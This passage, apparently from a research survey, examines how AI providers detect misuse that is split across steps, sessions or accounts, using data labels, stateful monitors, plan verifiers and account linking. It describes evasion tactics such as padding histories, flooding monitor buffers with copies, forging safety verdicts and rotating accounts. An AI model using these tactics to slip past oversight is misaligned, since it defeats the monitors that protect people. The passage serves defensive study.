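Brewer and Nash insist that the subject is the person, not the person paired with a program. Otherwise an analyst could read Bank A's files through one program and Bank B's through another. What counts as the subject is less clear for AI agents, because clearing an agent's context, the text it works from, removes what it has read, while a human analyst can't forget Bank A's plans overnight. An agent with an empty context and no stored notes can begin work on Bank B as a new subject, so a firm can have as many subjects as it needs.

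Meta's rule counts subjects this way, since a new session starts with a fresh context. This is safe only if nothing else carries over between sessions. An agent that writes a note about Bank A, loses its context and later reads the note is still the same subject for the purposes of the wall. In DecompBench, for example, agents whose context had been cleared still finished harmful tasks by using what earlier steps had left in the company's systems. Sandhu similarly argued that a consultant who has seen confidential information elsewhere should not start with an empty label. The same applies to an agent that inherits another agent's notes.

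Labels on stored data deal with much of this problem. In Costa and colleagues' model, anything a tool writes to storage gets the combined label of the data that went into it. Any session that reads the note about Bank A then comes under Bank A's restrictions. This works only if labels cover every place where the agent can leave information. If the agent saves the note with an outside service that does not keep labels, the note can come back looking like ordinary text. Zhou and Zhang also point out that a stored result can outlast the permission to read its source. They describe a system called GAAP that carries its record of disclosures from one task to the next.

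Users also remember what agents tell them. An analyst can ask one fresh agent about Bank A and another about Bank B, then compare the answers. Neither agent has broken the policy, but the analyst now has confidential information about both banks. The firm therefore needs a reading history for each person as well as for each agent, and it has to recognise when different accounts belong to the same person.

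### Which composites the rule catches

Chinese Wall rules and labels are suited to stopping composites that do harm by combining information or moving it to the wrong place. Suppose an agent reads confidential salaries, puts them into a summary and tries to email it to a stranger. Each step may look routine, but the summary keeps the restrictions of the salary data, so the system blocks the email without anyone having to judge whether the request looks suspicious.

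The rules don't help when the harm comes from the actions themselves. The clerk who steals through a false purchase reads only the company's own records. The clerk has permission to read all of them, and no two of them conflict. Preventing this fraud still requires separation of duty.

FIDES, CaMeL and Prudentia also do not defend against a dishonest user, because they treat the user as trustworthy and outside data as the source of danger. The espionage group that split its attacks into small jobs instructed Claude as the user, so these systems would have labelled its instructions trusted.

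Even when secrets are protected, an agent can reveal them through its actions. If an agent reads a confidential email and then books an appointment with a divorce lawyer, the booking reveals the subject of the email without copying any of its text. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES does not stop such indirect leaks. Preventing all of them would essentially mean blocking every action with publicly visible effects once the agent had read something secret. Zhou and Zhang describe LLMbda, a system with machine-checked proofs that bound how much changes in secret data can affect visible results, but only within its formal model.

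Finally, the provider may have no files to label and restrict. When an attacker splits a dangerous biology question into innocent-looking parts, the model answers them from what it learned in training. The provider could put certain topics in a conflict class instead, but it would then have to recognise the topic behind each question.

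## Monitors that judge the whole sequence

Forbidden sets, Chinese Wall rules and data labels catch only what someone has listed or labelled beforehand. A provider cannot list every way to split a dangerous biology question, but it can give the sequence of steps to a language model and ask what the steps would achieve together. The model may recognise a combination that nobody has listed, but it will miss some attacks and flag some harmless work. Researchers call a monitor stateful if it keeps information from earlier steps and uses it to judge later ones.

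### What a monitor reads, and when

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by three properties. Its view is the part of the record it reads, which may be the latest message or everything so far. Its cadence is when it gives a score, for example after every message or only after the agent's messages. Its scoring function turns the text into a number, from 1 to 10 in most of their tests. The operator chooses a threshold, and the monitor flags the record the first time a score reaches it.

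A monitor that scores only messages from the user and from tools can never flag the agent's own actions. A monitor that rereads the whole record after every message is expensive to run. For 30 messages of equal length, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 messages' worth of text, 15.5 times as much as a monitor that reads each message once. Cheap models can do some of this work, though. On split tasks, full-history monitors kept an AUC of at least 0.90 even with Qwen3.5 2B, the smallest model that Pramod and colleagues tried.

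### The 30 most suspicious prompts

A user's history can be too long for a model to read at once, so the monitor needs a way to choose from it. Brown and colleagues, who split the biology questions described earlier, built a defence that works as follows:

1. A guard model, Llama Guard 3, scores each new prompt by itself.
2. The system keeps the user's 30 highest-scoring prompts, however old they are.
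3. It shows these prompts, from most to least suspicious, to a judge model, which looks for a pattern of misuse.
4. If the judge labels the user harmful, the system refuses the user's further requests.

With Llama-3-70B as the judge, this raised the AUC from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86. With Llama Guard, which is about a ninth the size and which the researchers had trained on examples of the attack, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. So Llama-3-70B was better at connecting the prompts, even though it was worse at judging them one at a time.

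The users in this test were artificial, each assembled from 10 to 400 prompts. Brown and colleagues had trained the guard on a fifth of the available prompts, both safe and unsafe, but a provider facing a new attack would know less about it. The defence also requires the provider to trace all of a person's prompts to one stable account.

Keeping only the latest prompts would be simpler, and it worked well when about half of an attacker's prompts were harmful. But an attacker can push evidence out of the window by asking harmless questions. If an attack has six steps with 40 harmless prompts between consecutive steps, a window of the latest 50 prompts never contains more than two steps.

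The buffer of suspicious prompts can hold all six steps if the guard ranks them above most of the harmless prompts. With an AUC of 0.76, a harmless prompt outranks a harmful one 24 percent of the time, so an average of 48 of the 200 harmless prompts in the example would outrank any given step. The buffer has only 30 places. Recipes and homework would probably rank lower, because the 0.76 comes from a test in which even the safe prompts concerned dangerous biology. An attacker would therefore do better padding the history with questions from the same field. Brown and colleagues found that the buffer worked better than the window against padding, but that heavy padding still raised false positives considerably for every classifier they tried.

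The buffer may also disadvantage heavy users. If the guard flags 3 percent of a biologist's ordinary prompts as suspicious, 1,000 prompts are enough to fill the buffer's 30 places.

### What the user has obtained

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, record what a user has received instead of what the user asked for. Experts first list the components of each attack. For phishing, these might be a form that captures passwords, an email template and instructions for putting the page online. After each session, a model reads only the assistant's output and marks which components it supplied. If vⱼ is the row of ones and zeros for session j, the user's inventory after n sessions is

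V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ,

so a component stays in the inventory once any session has supplied it. The system flags the user when the inventory contains a set share of the components of any listed attack. Harmless sessions add nothing to the inventory, and neither does asking for the same component twice.

Isak and Dressman compared this with two other monitors on 336 cases, using the same model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, in all three:

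| What the monitor judges | Attacks caught (%) | Flags that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 44.6 | 96.2 |
| The 20 most suspicious messages together | 72.0 | 94.5 |
| The inventory of components | 75.0 | about 95 |

Most of the improvement came simply from combining sessions. The inventory caught only about five more attacks than the buffer, assuming half of the cases were attacks.

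The buffer was also vulnerable to repeated messages. When the researchers filled the history with copies of one session's messages, the buffer caught 71 percent of attacks at 15 copies but only 44 percent at 20. It had 20 places, so 20 copies of a single message could fill it. The inventory caught between 62 and 73 percent throughout. Deleting exact duplicates would protect the buffer against this trick, but an attacker could reword the copies.

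The inventory also depends on a list, so it can't catch an attack whose components nobody has written down. But it is more flexible than a list of forbidden actions, because a model recognises a password form however the user describes it. Isak and Dressman tested the inventory on only two kinds of attack, phishing and making an improvised incendiary weapon.

Anthropic's method for monitoring agents that operate a computer does not need a complete list of harmful uses. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A single click looks the same in either case, so telling them apart requires looking at the overall pattern of use.

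A model first reduces each interaction to a summary of a few hundred tokens (short pieces of text). A model then reads hundreds of these summaries in one context and writes a report, usually about a single user. The report assigns a level of harm and cites particular interactions so that a human reviewer can check them. The instructions describe known harms, but the model is also supposed to flag anything else that looks clearly harmful. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the instructions had not mentioned.

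Staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and rated 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough, and 98 percent complete enough, to judge harm. Sumers and colleagues don't report what share of abusive users the system catches, or how many harmless users it flags. A summary can also drop a detail that matters only in combination with one from a later session. Isak and Dressman make this objection to compressed histories in general.

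### Whether the flag comes in time

Nobody can take back stolen data, so it matters when a monitor raises a flag. Most tests measure only whether it raises one, but the benchmark that Pramod and colleagues built at Oxford also measures the timing. It contains about 6,200 synthetic records, and the researchers ran 17 monitor configurations on it. For the split tasks, the model Gemma 4 wrote both the agent's messages and the simulated tool replies.

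In one record, the agent drafts a fake security email at message 14. At message 25 it commits to sending the email to a company's staff. It then collects their passwords and logs in. At message 67 it commits to mailing the company's financial data to the attacker, and it does so at message 68. Write E for the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful, and X for the tool call that completes the harmful goal. The harm window is the stretch from E to X, here messages 25 to 68. If t* is the position of the monitor's first flag, the monitor earns interval credit when

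E ≤ t* ≤ X.

A monitor's overall interval credit is the share of harmful records on which it receives interval credit. The median window is 10 messages for split tasks and 2 for prompt injections.

These results use Gemma 4 as the monitor. Both percentages for split tasks were measured with false positives capped at 10 percent of harmless records.

| What the monitor judges | AUC, split tasks | Attacks flagged (%) | First flag in window (%) | AUC, injections |
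|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.90 | 78 | 33 | 0.92 |
| The whole history, for harmful intent | 0.96 | 96 | 17 | 0.52 |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole history | 0.95 | 94 | 43 | 0.99 |
| Passages that a first model quotes from the history | 0.95 | 93 | 50 | 0.99 |

Reading the whole history raised the share of attacks flagged from 78 to 96 percent. But a monitor that read one message at a time already had an AUC of 0.90, so many of these attacks must contain a step that looks bad by itself, such as logging in with stolen passwords. Such attacks are easier to catch than strict composite harms, in which no single step looks bad.

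The wording of the question greatly affected when the monitor first raised a flag. When the monitor was asked to look for harmful intent in the whole history, its first flag fell within the window in only 17 percent of cases. This rose to 43 percent when it was given the same history but asked about the agent's current action. Asking about the current action also worked on prompt injections, unlike asking about intent.

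Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. The intent monitor often flagged the user's request one message before the agent agreed to it. After an adjustment for this, the intent monitor did about as well as the action monitor. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early flags and found that many fell on preparatory steps and one came before anything harmful had appeared.

They give early flags no credit because such flags interrupt the agent before it has done anything wrong. This is too strict for a provider that mainly wants to stop attacks. The record is harmful, an early flag would prevent the harm, and the limit on false positives already counts against a monitor that flags everything. Early flags are a problem when a person has to confirm them. Before message 25 in the phishing example, the agent has only searched, drafted a document and created an account, so a reviewer might well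 let it continue. The 17 percent therefore shows how badly the monitor locates the harm, while the 96 percent is closer to the share of attacks it would interrupt.

The start of each window is uncertain because a model, Claude Opus 5, chose it. When GPT-5.6 Sol independently labelled 40 of the records, it chose the same message in 27. The two models disagreed mainly about whether an action was harmful at all. Because the windows are so short, starting them four messages earlier raised the interval credit of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points, though their ranking stayed the same. The credits are also somewhat inflated, since Pramod and colleagues picked the best threshold after seeing the results. Fixing it beforehand lowered Gemma 4's credit on split tasks by about 12 points on average.

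The window suits strict composites poorly because it starts at the first action that is harmful in itself, and a strict composite may have no such action. Claude Opus 5 found no such action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful split-task records. The researchers left those records out of the timing results, which may therefore exclude some of the purest composites in the benchmark.

### Flags on requests that the agent refuses

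Pramod and colleagues tested whether monitors respond to what the agent does or only to how the conversation sounds. They made copies of harmful records in which the agent refuses at some point. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, it had done no harm, but monitors that judge actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these copies on most models. The intent monitor typically scored the refusal message itself between 8 and 9.3 out of 10.

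Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives, which is right if the monitor is meant to halt the agent, because the agent has already refused. A provider that judges users may still find the flags useful, since someone whose request was refused may try again in smaller pieces, and the refused request would then be evidence. But the provider should record it as a refused attempt, or a reviewer may think that the agent complied.

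None of these records came from an attacker who was trying to fool the monitor. A monitor that reads more of the sequence gives such an attacker more room to plant text for it to read. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested their own monitor by having six people with full knowledge of how it worked attack it for two months. Some attackers inserted forged approvals and forged verdicts from other safety systems. The monitor caught 82 percent of the 644 sessions that used this tactic, and all 29 sessions that simply split a task within one conversation.

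### How many flags are right

Half of the records in a benchmark may be harmful, but misuse is rare in ordinary traffic. Suppose that 1 record in 10,000 is harmful, which is an assumption and not a measurement. Take a monitor that catches 95 percent of harmful records and flags 10 percent of harmless ones, roughly like the full-history monitor above. For a million records, this gives:

| | Records | Flags |
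|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 99,990 |

Only about one in 1,050 flags is correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 10 percent to about 0.01 percent without any loss of recall.

The same arithmetic applies to the inventory. About 95 percent of its flags were correct in Isak and Dressman's test. If half of their cases were attacks, its false-positive rate was about 3.6 percent. At that rate, only about one flag in 480 would be correct if one record in 10,000 were an attack.

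Raising the threshold does not always help. Some monitors give the highest possible score to so many harmless records that no threshold keeps false positives below even 10 percent. On prompt injections, the intent monitor's lowest possible false positive rate was 63 percent. Pramod and colleagues measured false positives for split tasks on about 525 harmless records, which is too few to show whether a monitor is good enough. A monitor that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of around 0.6 percent, and at that rate about one flag in 60 would be right.

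A second check can remove many of the false flags. A slower model or a person might review the 100,085 flagged records, keeping 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly keeping 1 percent of the harmless ones. That would leave about 90 correct flags and 1,000 false ones, or one correct flag in 12. This works only if the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. For example, both may mistake a legitimate security tester's work for harmful activity.

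A monitor in real use can flag far less than 10 percent of what it reads. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations, or fewer than one in 10,000, triggered alerts of moderate severity, and many of those came from deliberate tests. No real conversation triggered the highest level. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, which is encouraging, but it may have missed cases that employees didn't notice either. It also looked for agents that misbehave, not for users who split up an attack.

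### What companies do with a flag

The response to a flag determines how many false alarms a company can tolerate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reads an agent's whole run and looks for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue, so a false alarm only interrupts the user briefly. In replays of earlier runs, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity, but it gives no figures. Asking the user to decide makes sense when the agent is at fault, but offers no protection when the user is the attacker.

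Among its safeguards against cyber misuse of GPT-5.5, OpenAI lists a conversation monitor and, separately, "actor level enforcement" for dangerous users. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns customers that it may temporarily limit their access while it reviews suspicious activity. GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledges that they can get in the way of harmless users. The tenfold increase is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the blocked activity was actually harmful.

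ChatGPT also carries some information from one conversation to the next for safety purposes. A specialised model writes short factual notes about serious warning signs that users may harm themselves or others. OpenAI describes these notes as "narrowly scoped, kept only for a limited time" (quoted in Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time*). OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cyber safety, where splitting a task is a more obvious danger.

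### Checking a plan before anyone carries it out

In some systems, a model called an orchestrator divides a request into subtasks before handing them to other agents, so the whole sequence is available before the first step. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), a paper from an AAAI symposium, proposes checking the sequence at that point.

In one example, an employee asks for live customer account data to be available on board members' personal devices before a meeting. The orchestrator plans subtasks to extract the records, convert their format, and publish them to an outside service that refreshes automatically. Each looks like routine office work, and the guard models allow all three. Together, the subtasks publish personal data outside the company without the approval company policy requires. This can happen even if the employee didn't split up the request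 or know about the policy.

Ahad and colleagues call the check a compositional intent verifier. In a single call, a language model reads the whole plan and returns "safe", "unsafe" or "uncertain". To call a plan unsafe, it has to cite the policy clause that the plan violates. Fixed rules also trace where data would flow, much like the labels in FIDES, but before the work starts.

Across 14 scenarios, the verifier classified 10 plans as unsafe and the other 4 as uncertain. It classified none of 8 harmless plans as unsafe. Ahad and colleagues report that the verifier and the data-flow rules together detected all 10 confirmed attacks, but they count an attack as confirmed only if the verifier classifies it as unsafe, so the verifier could not have missed one. The 10 out of 14 figure is more informative, although the 4 uncertain plans may not all have been real violations. Another model rated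 all four as violations, but it also flagged 5 of 14 plans written to comply with the policy. Eight harmless plans is also a very small sample, since a verifier with a true false-positive rate of 30 percent would pass all eight about 6 percent of the time.

Ahad and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their further claim that no better check on single subtasks could close the gap. When they asked a language model to reason about each plan step by step, it found a violation within a single step in all 14 scenarios. The guard models had missed these steps, but a more capable judge of single steps might have caught many of them. As with the Oxford records, the test doesn't cleanly separate the benefit of seeing the whole sequence from the benefit of using a better judge.

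Checking plans nevertheless takes only one model call per plan, and it happens before any damage. It works only if there is a complete plan and the agents follow it. An agent that chooses each step after seeing the result of the last has no complete plan to check. An attacker can also hide the plan from the provider, as the espionage group did by keeping it in its own software.

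## Linking steps across accounts and services

A monitor can judge a sequence of actions only after someone has linked its steps. The methods described so far mostly assume this is easy, because they treat each account as one person. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and Isak and Dressman tested their inventory of components only on attackers who keep a single user ID.

The assumption can fail in two ways. If one person's steps are spread across several accounts, each account's history is incomplete. If the system joins accounts that belong to different people, the combined history belongs to no single person. Suppose an attack has four components, and 2 percent of honest users pick up any given component for innocent reasons, independently of the others. An attacker who collects each component through a different account never has more than one in any inventory. If the provider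 responds by pooling everyone who shares an internet address, an office of 100 honest people has any given component with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87, and all four with probability 0.87⁴, or about 57 percent, compared with about one in 6 million for a single honest user.

### What each observer sees

| Where the steps are | What a provider sees |
|---|---|
| Several accounts with one provider | every step, under different names |
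| One account that a reseller shares among customers | many people's steps under one name |
| Several providers | its own part |
| A provider and a privately run model | its own part, while nobody but the attacker sees the rest |

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an example of the first arrangement. A Russian-speaking malware author used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account. OpenAI still had all the conversations, but the evidence was scattered across accounts.

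Resellers cause the opposite problem by putting many users behind one account. Anthropic found that someone had used a reseller's account to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The reseller had more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A monitor that treated the account as one user would have mixed the virus research with everyone else's work.

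Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes a group that used ChatGPT to refine phishing software it wanted to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said investigators get "just a glimpse" of such operations. A research platform that Anthropic investigated automatically sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse, which left no refusals for Anthropic to examine.

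A model that runs on the attacker's own computers, like the weak model in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, leaves no record with any provider. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. OpenAI learned what followed only because the user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT and that the wider effort used locally run models.

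### What ties accounts together

Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through identifiers that are harder to acquire in large numbers than user IDs, such as payment cards, login tokens, internet addresses and device fingerprints (combinations of settings that distinguish one device from another). They leave testing these links to future work.

Threat reports give some idea of how companies link activity across accounts and services. In the phishing case in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. Anthropic found that logins to the orthopoxvirus account came through proxies (servers that hide where a connection comes from) that a banned group of accounts had also used.

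Providers can also link steps by the content of the work. In another *Cyber Operation* (2025) case from OpenAI, a Russian-speaking operator used several accounts. ChatGPT refused direct requests for malware, so the operator asked for building blocks that OpenAI calls "not inherently malicious", and probably assembled them elsewhere. The operator returned to the same code in different conversations, a pattern a provider can look for. This is one of the closest real cases to a composite harm, although OpenAI could not observe the assembly.

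OpenAI also caught the malware author who kept changing accounts, but that case is weaker evidence for linking. Some of the requests looked suspicious by themselves, such as one for help exempting files from Windows' virus scanner. OpenAI credits its "scaled cyber abuse detection process" but doesn't say whether the process connected the accounts or flagged them one by one.

Such reports contain only the cases that companies caught. One failure became public after a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, which left eight people dead, according to DW. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return. But it discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public. The case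 shows that a provider can fail to connect even two accounts of one person it has already banned, although it did not involve a split task.

Bans also achieve little if new accounts are easy to get. The operator of the research platform regained access to Claude within days and was soon using accounts under new identities. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second pool of accounts. An earlier network of more than 20,000 accounts was spread across Anthropic's own service and third-party cloud platforms, so Anthropic could not stop it at any single point.

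Anthropic tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them all together. It can also require users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or of access from a country it doesn't serve. Neither method is certain to identify the right person. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from two other companies. In another case, criminals spent about three weeks using a victim's stolen API key, a credential that lets software use the model, so the account's payment details would have led to the victim.

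### Grouping similar activity

A provider can also start from activity instead of a suspicious account. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find patterns across conversations. One model summarises each conversation, and a second turns each summary into a list of numbers, with similar lists for summaries that have similar meanings. An algorithm uses these numbers to group the conversations, and a model writes a description of each group. Staff can then investigate groups that look suspicious.

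Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Clio also found accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and others that resold access to Claude. A search for identical text would have missed several of these cases. Analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49 in 2024.

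Clio sorted 94 percent of about 19,500 artificial conversations into the right categories. This measures how well it recognises topics, not what share of coordinated accounts it finds or how often it groups unconnected users who share an interest.

A more basic limitation of grouping by similarity is that the steps of a composite harm usually differ from each other. Accounts that copy a model's abilities or produce spam end up in the same group because they send many variations of one request. But if four accounts separately ask for a login page, an email template, a mailing script and hosting instructions, the topics may not distinguish them from four unrelated users. The provider needs another link, such as a shared device or a repeated piece of code, before it can consider those requests together.

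A provider may be able to detect coordination without being able to identify the people behind it. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) studies this problem with Amazon reviews. Its method measures how distorted the outcomes are in different places without looking at identities, then checks which accounts repeatedly took part where the distortion occurred. In a test where manipulators and honest users were equally active, counting activity was no better than guessing, while this method had an AUC of 0.744. But because the method relies on account reuse to identify manipulators, it could still detect distortion when it could no longer identify the accounts. An AI provider could then block the prompt for everyone, but would not know which accounts to ban.

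### Sharing between companies

Providers can tell each other about attackers they have found. Anthropic gave other laboratories details of the dating-app studio that used their models alongside Claude. According to Axios, OpenAI confirmed that an actor it had disrupted was the same one described in an Anthropic report.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, also signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no figures.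 Its *Progress Update* announces a plan to include other frontier companies.

This helps a company recognise an attacker whom another company has already identified. It does not link two halves of an attack if each half looked harmless to the company that saw it, because neither company has a reason to report anything. To find such attacks, companies would have to compare the conversations of people nobody suspects.

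### Adding up cash

For decades, American banks have had to add up split transactions. Under the Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations, a bank must report a cash transaction of more than $10,000 to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau. It must treat several transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and either the cash paid in or the cash paid out totals more than $10,000 in one business day. A customer who deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon has made a reportable deposit of $11,000.

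If the customer uses two banks, neither has to file this report. But splitting transactions in order to evade the report is a crime called structuring, whether it involves one bank or several, and even if the money is honestly earned. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. Banks must also report suspicious transactions that total at least $5,000, so a week of $9,000 deposits can be reported even if no single day exceeds the daily limit. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects banks from liability when they share suspicions of money laundering with each other under its rules.

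Evidence on how well this works is mixed. Banks and other businesses filed 20.8 million of the cash reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that law enforcement agencies had accessed about 5 percent of those filed over the previous decade. That figure is little help in judging deterrence, since nobody can count the launderers who avoided banks because of the rule.

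The harm to honest people is easier to document. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the money had a legal source in 91 percent of a sample of 278 structuring seizures by the tax authorities. Congress responded in 2019 by limiting such seizures to money that comes from crime or was structured to hide another crime.

The $10,000 threshold has no good equivalent for AI. A bank can add any two deposits without knowing what they are for, because dollars are interchangeable, but a question about web forms and a question about email don't add up to a meaningful total. Isak and Dressman's inventory provides units for adding up requests, but only for attacks that experts have already broken down into parts.

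The offence of structuring carries over better to AI services. A provider can forbid people to use several accounts to get around its safeguards, whatever each request contains. Anthropic applied a similar principle to the role-play accounts that Clio found. It removed them because they were coordinated, though it does not usually remove an account for a single request for explicit content. As in banking, the provider has to prove that the purpose was evasion, since people also have separate accounts for work and home.

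### Adding up DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. But a buyer could split a dangerous sequence among several suppliers so that none of them receives all of it.

Unlike sums of money, DNA fragments have to fit together in a particular order, and a computer can check whether a set of them covers a known dangerous sequence. A long enough fragment may also match a dangerous virus and nothing harmless, in which case one supplier can recognise it without seeing the other orders. The minimum fragment length that suppliers check therefore matters a great deal.

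The US government's 2024 screening framework set this length at 200 letters of genetic code, to fall to 50 in October 2026. It required recipients of federal research funding to buy from suppliers that followed it. An executive order in May 2025 called for a revised or new framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without one. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary, while the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025.

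Tests suggest that screening has been easy to get past. Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at MIT reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers filled their orders for disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Because the researchers disguised the fragments as well as dividing them, the result doesn't show how many suppliers would have missed an order that was only divided.

Because the comparison is mechanical, software can do it without exposing the customer's work. SecureDNA, a free screening service, checks orders in encrypted form. Requests to an AI model are harder to handle this way, because a question about purifying a protein contains no part of a weapon for software to match. A monitor has to read the text and guess how the answers will be used.

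### What linking costs

A provider can connect steps taken months apart only if it keeps records for that long. Some customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider does not store their conversations. Clio's safety analysis excludes certain trusted organisations with such agreements. The research platform that Anthropic investigated used a zero-retention service to hide its content, and its users continued to reach Claude through such services after the bans. Anthropic concludes that safe access to its most capable biology models requires some data retention. But a hospital or law firm may have good reason not to want its conversations stored.

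Stored conversations can also expose people who never chose the provider. Anthropic found that the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude, probably without telling them. The requests contained confidential company documents and working passwords. In uncovering the forwarding, Anthropic also examined the work of people who believed they were using another company's model.

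Such searches will mostly cover people who have done nothing dangerous. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Systems that group conversations can protect privacy, but they protect it less when used for enforcement. For general research, Clio discards small groups and has a model remove any description that contains private information. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops both protections and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to accounts. Staff review the conversations before acting, so no account is banned on the basis of a group alone.

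The protections used for general research may be weaker than they appear. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio containing artificial medical conversations. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and planted conversations designed to make Clio's description of a group of conversations reveal the target's disease. This worked for up to 65 percent of targets, and the extracted answers were almost always right. The success rate fell when Clio analysed many more conversations.

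Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside institutions study Claude usage with it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes an additional privacy audit, in which testers failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider outsiders who plant conversations and then read the published results. Their attack depends on seeing those results, so it is less of a threat to safety investigations whose results only a few employees can see.

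Identity checks make it harder to hold many accounts, but they exclude people who can't pass them. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official identification. Others, such as dissidents who fear that a government will obtain the provider's records, have documents but good reasons not to show them. A well-funded attacker can buy stolen identities to get past the checks.

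Sharing between providers also raises a competition law problem. Rivals that exchange lists of unwanted customers could use them to agree on whom to serve, and a person one company wrongly banned might lose access to all of them. The Frontier Model Forum says that its system complies with competition law, but that uncertainty about what companies may share can discourage sharing. A narrow sharing agreement reduces these risks but does not cover most split attacks.

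### Collecting less

A provider can control the most dangerous uses of its models without identifying every user. It can block high-risk biology requests by default and allow them for researchers who prove who they are and where they work. Other users, such as students and cooks, can remain anonymous. Anthropic favours this combination of filters and verified access for advanced biology.

One of its cases suggests that such limits help even when the user hides their identity. A researcher working on dangerous bird flu used a privacy-protecting email service and reached Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The filters on stronger models blocked this kind of work without needing to know who the researcher was, so the researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic's own estimate is that these models provided mostly clerical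 help, far less than a stronger model could have given.

Limits by domain miss composites whose steps lie outside the restricted domains, such as the requests that make up a purchase fraud. They also have to separate allowed from blocked requests within each domain. In two other cases, the filter largely didn't hinder researchers who redesigned toxins with Claude's help, because it deliberately targets known weapons with catastrophic potential and not new compounds that might become medicines. Verifying researchers isn't enough either, since a verified researcher can lend someone an account.

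Providers can also keep less about each person. Isak and Dressman's method needs only a row of ones and zeros from each session, so a provider could delete the conversation after extracting the row. The row would still be sensitive, and a user who disputed a flag could no longer point to the original text. As a compromise, a provider could keep text only from sessions that supplied a listed component and delete it after a fixed period, although attackers who wait longer than that period would escape detection.

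Some composites also require a service that has its own reasons to check customers. Someone who collects instructions for making a virus through forty anonymous accounts may still need to order DNA, and someone who plans a fraud still needs an account to receive the money. A check by that service can stop the harm without linking the forty accounts, but it can't stop harms that need only information or software.

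## Separating duties among AI agents

A company that runs its own agents knows who is behind each account because it created the accounts. It can let one agent request payments and another approve them, and it will know which agent did what. A second agent is a check only if the first can't finish the task without it, so assigning several agents to a task isn't enough by itself.

### Counting the agents an outcome needs

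*AuthorityLens* offers a way to measure this. The method starts from a list of outcomes that matter, such as a payment reaching a client or the deletion of a file outside the project. For each outcome, it identifies the minimal sufficient coalitions, the groups with no unnecessary members that can bring it about. Two numbers then summarise the system:

system authority = share of the listed outcomes that some coalition can bring about

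authority separation = average size of the smallest coalition, over the outcomes that are reachable

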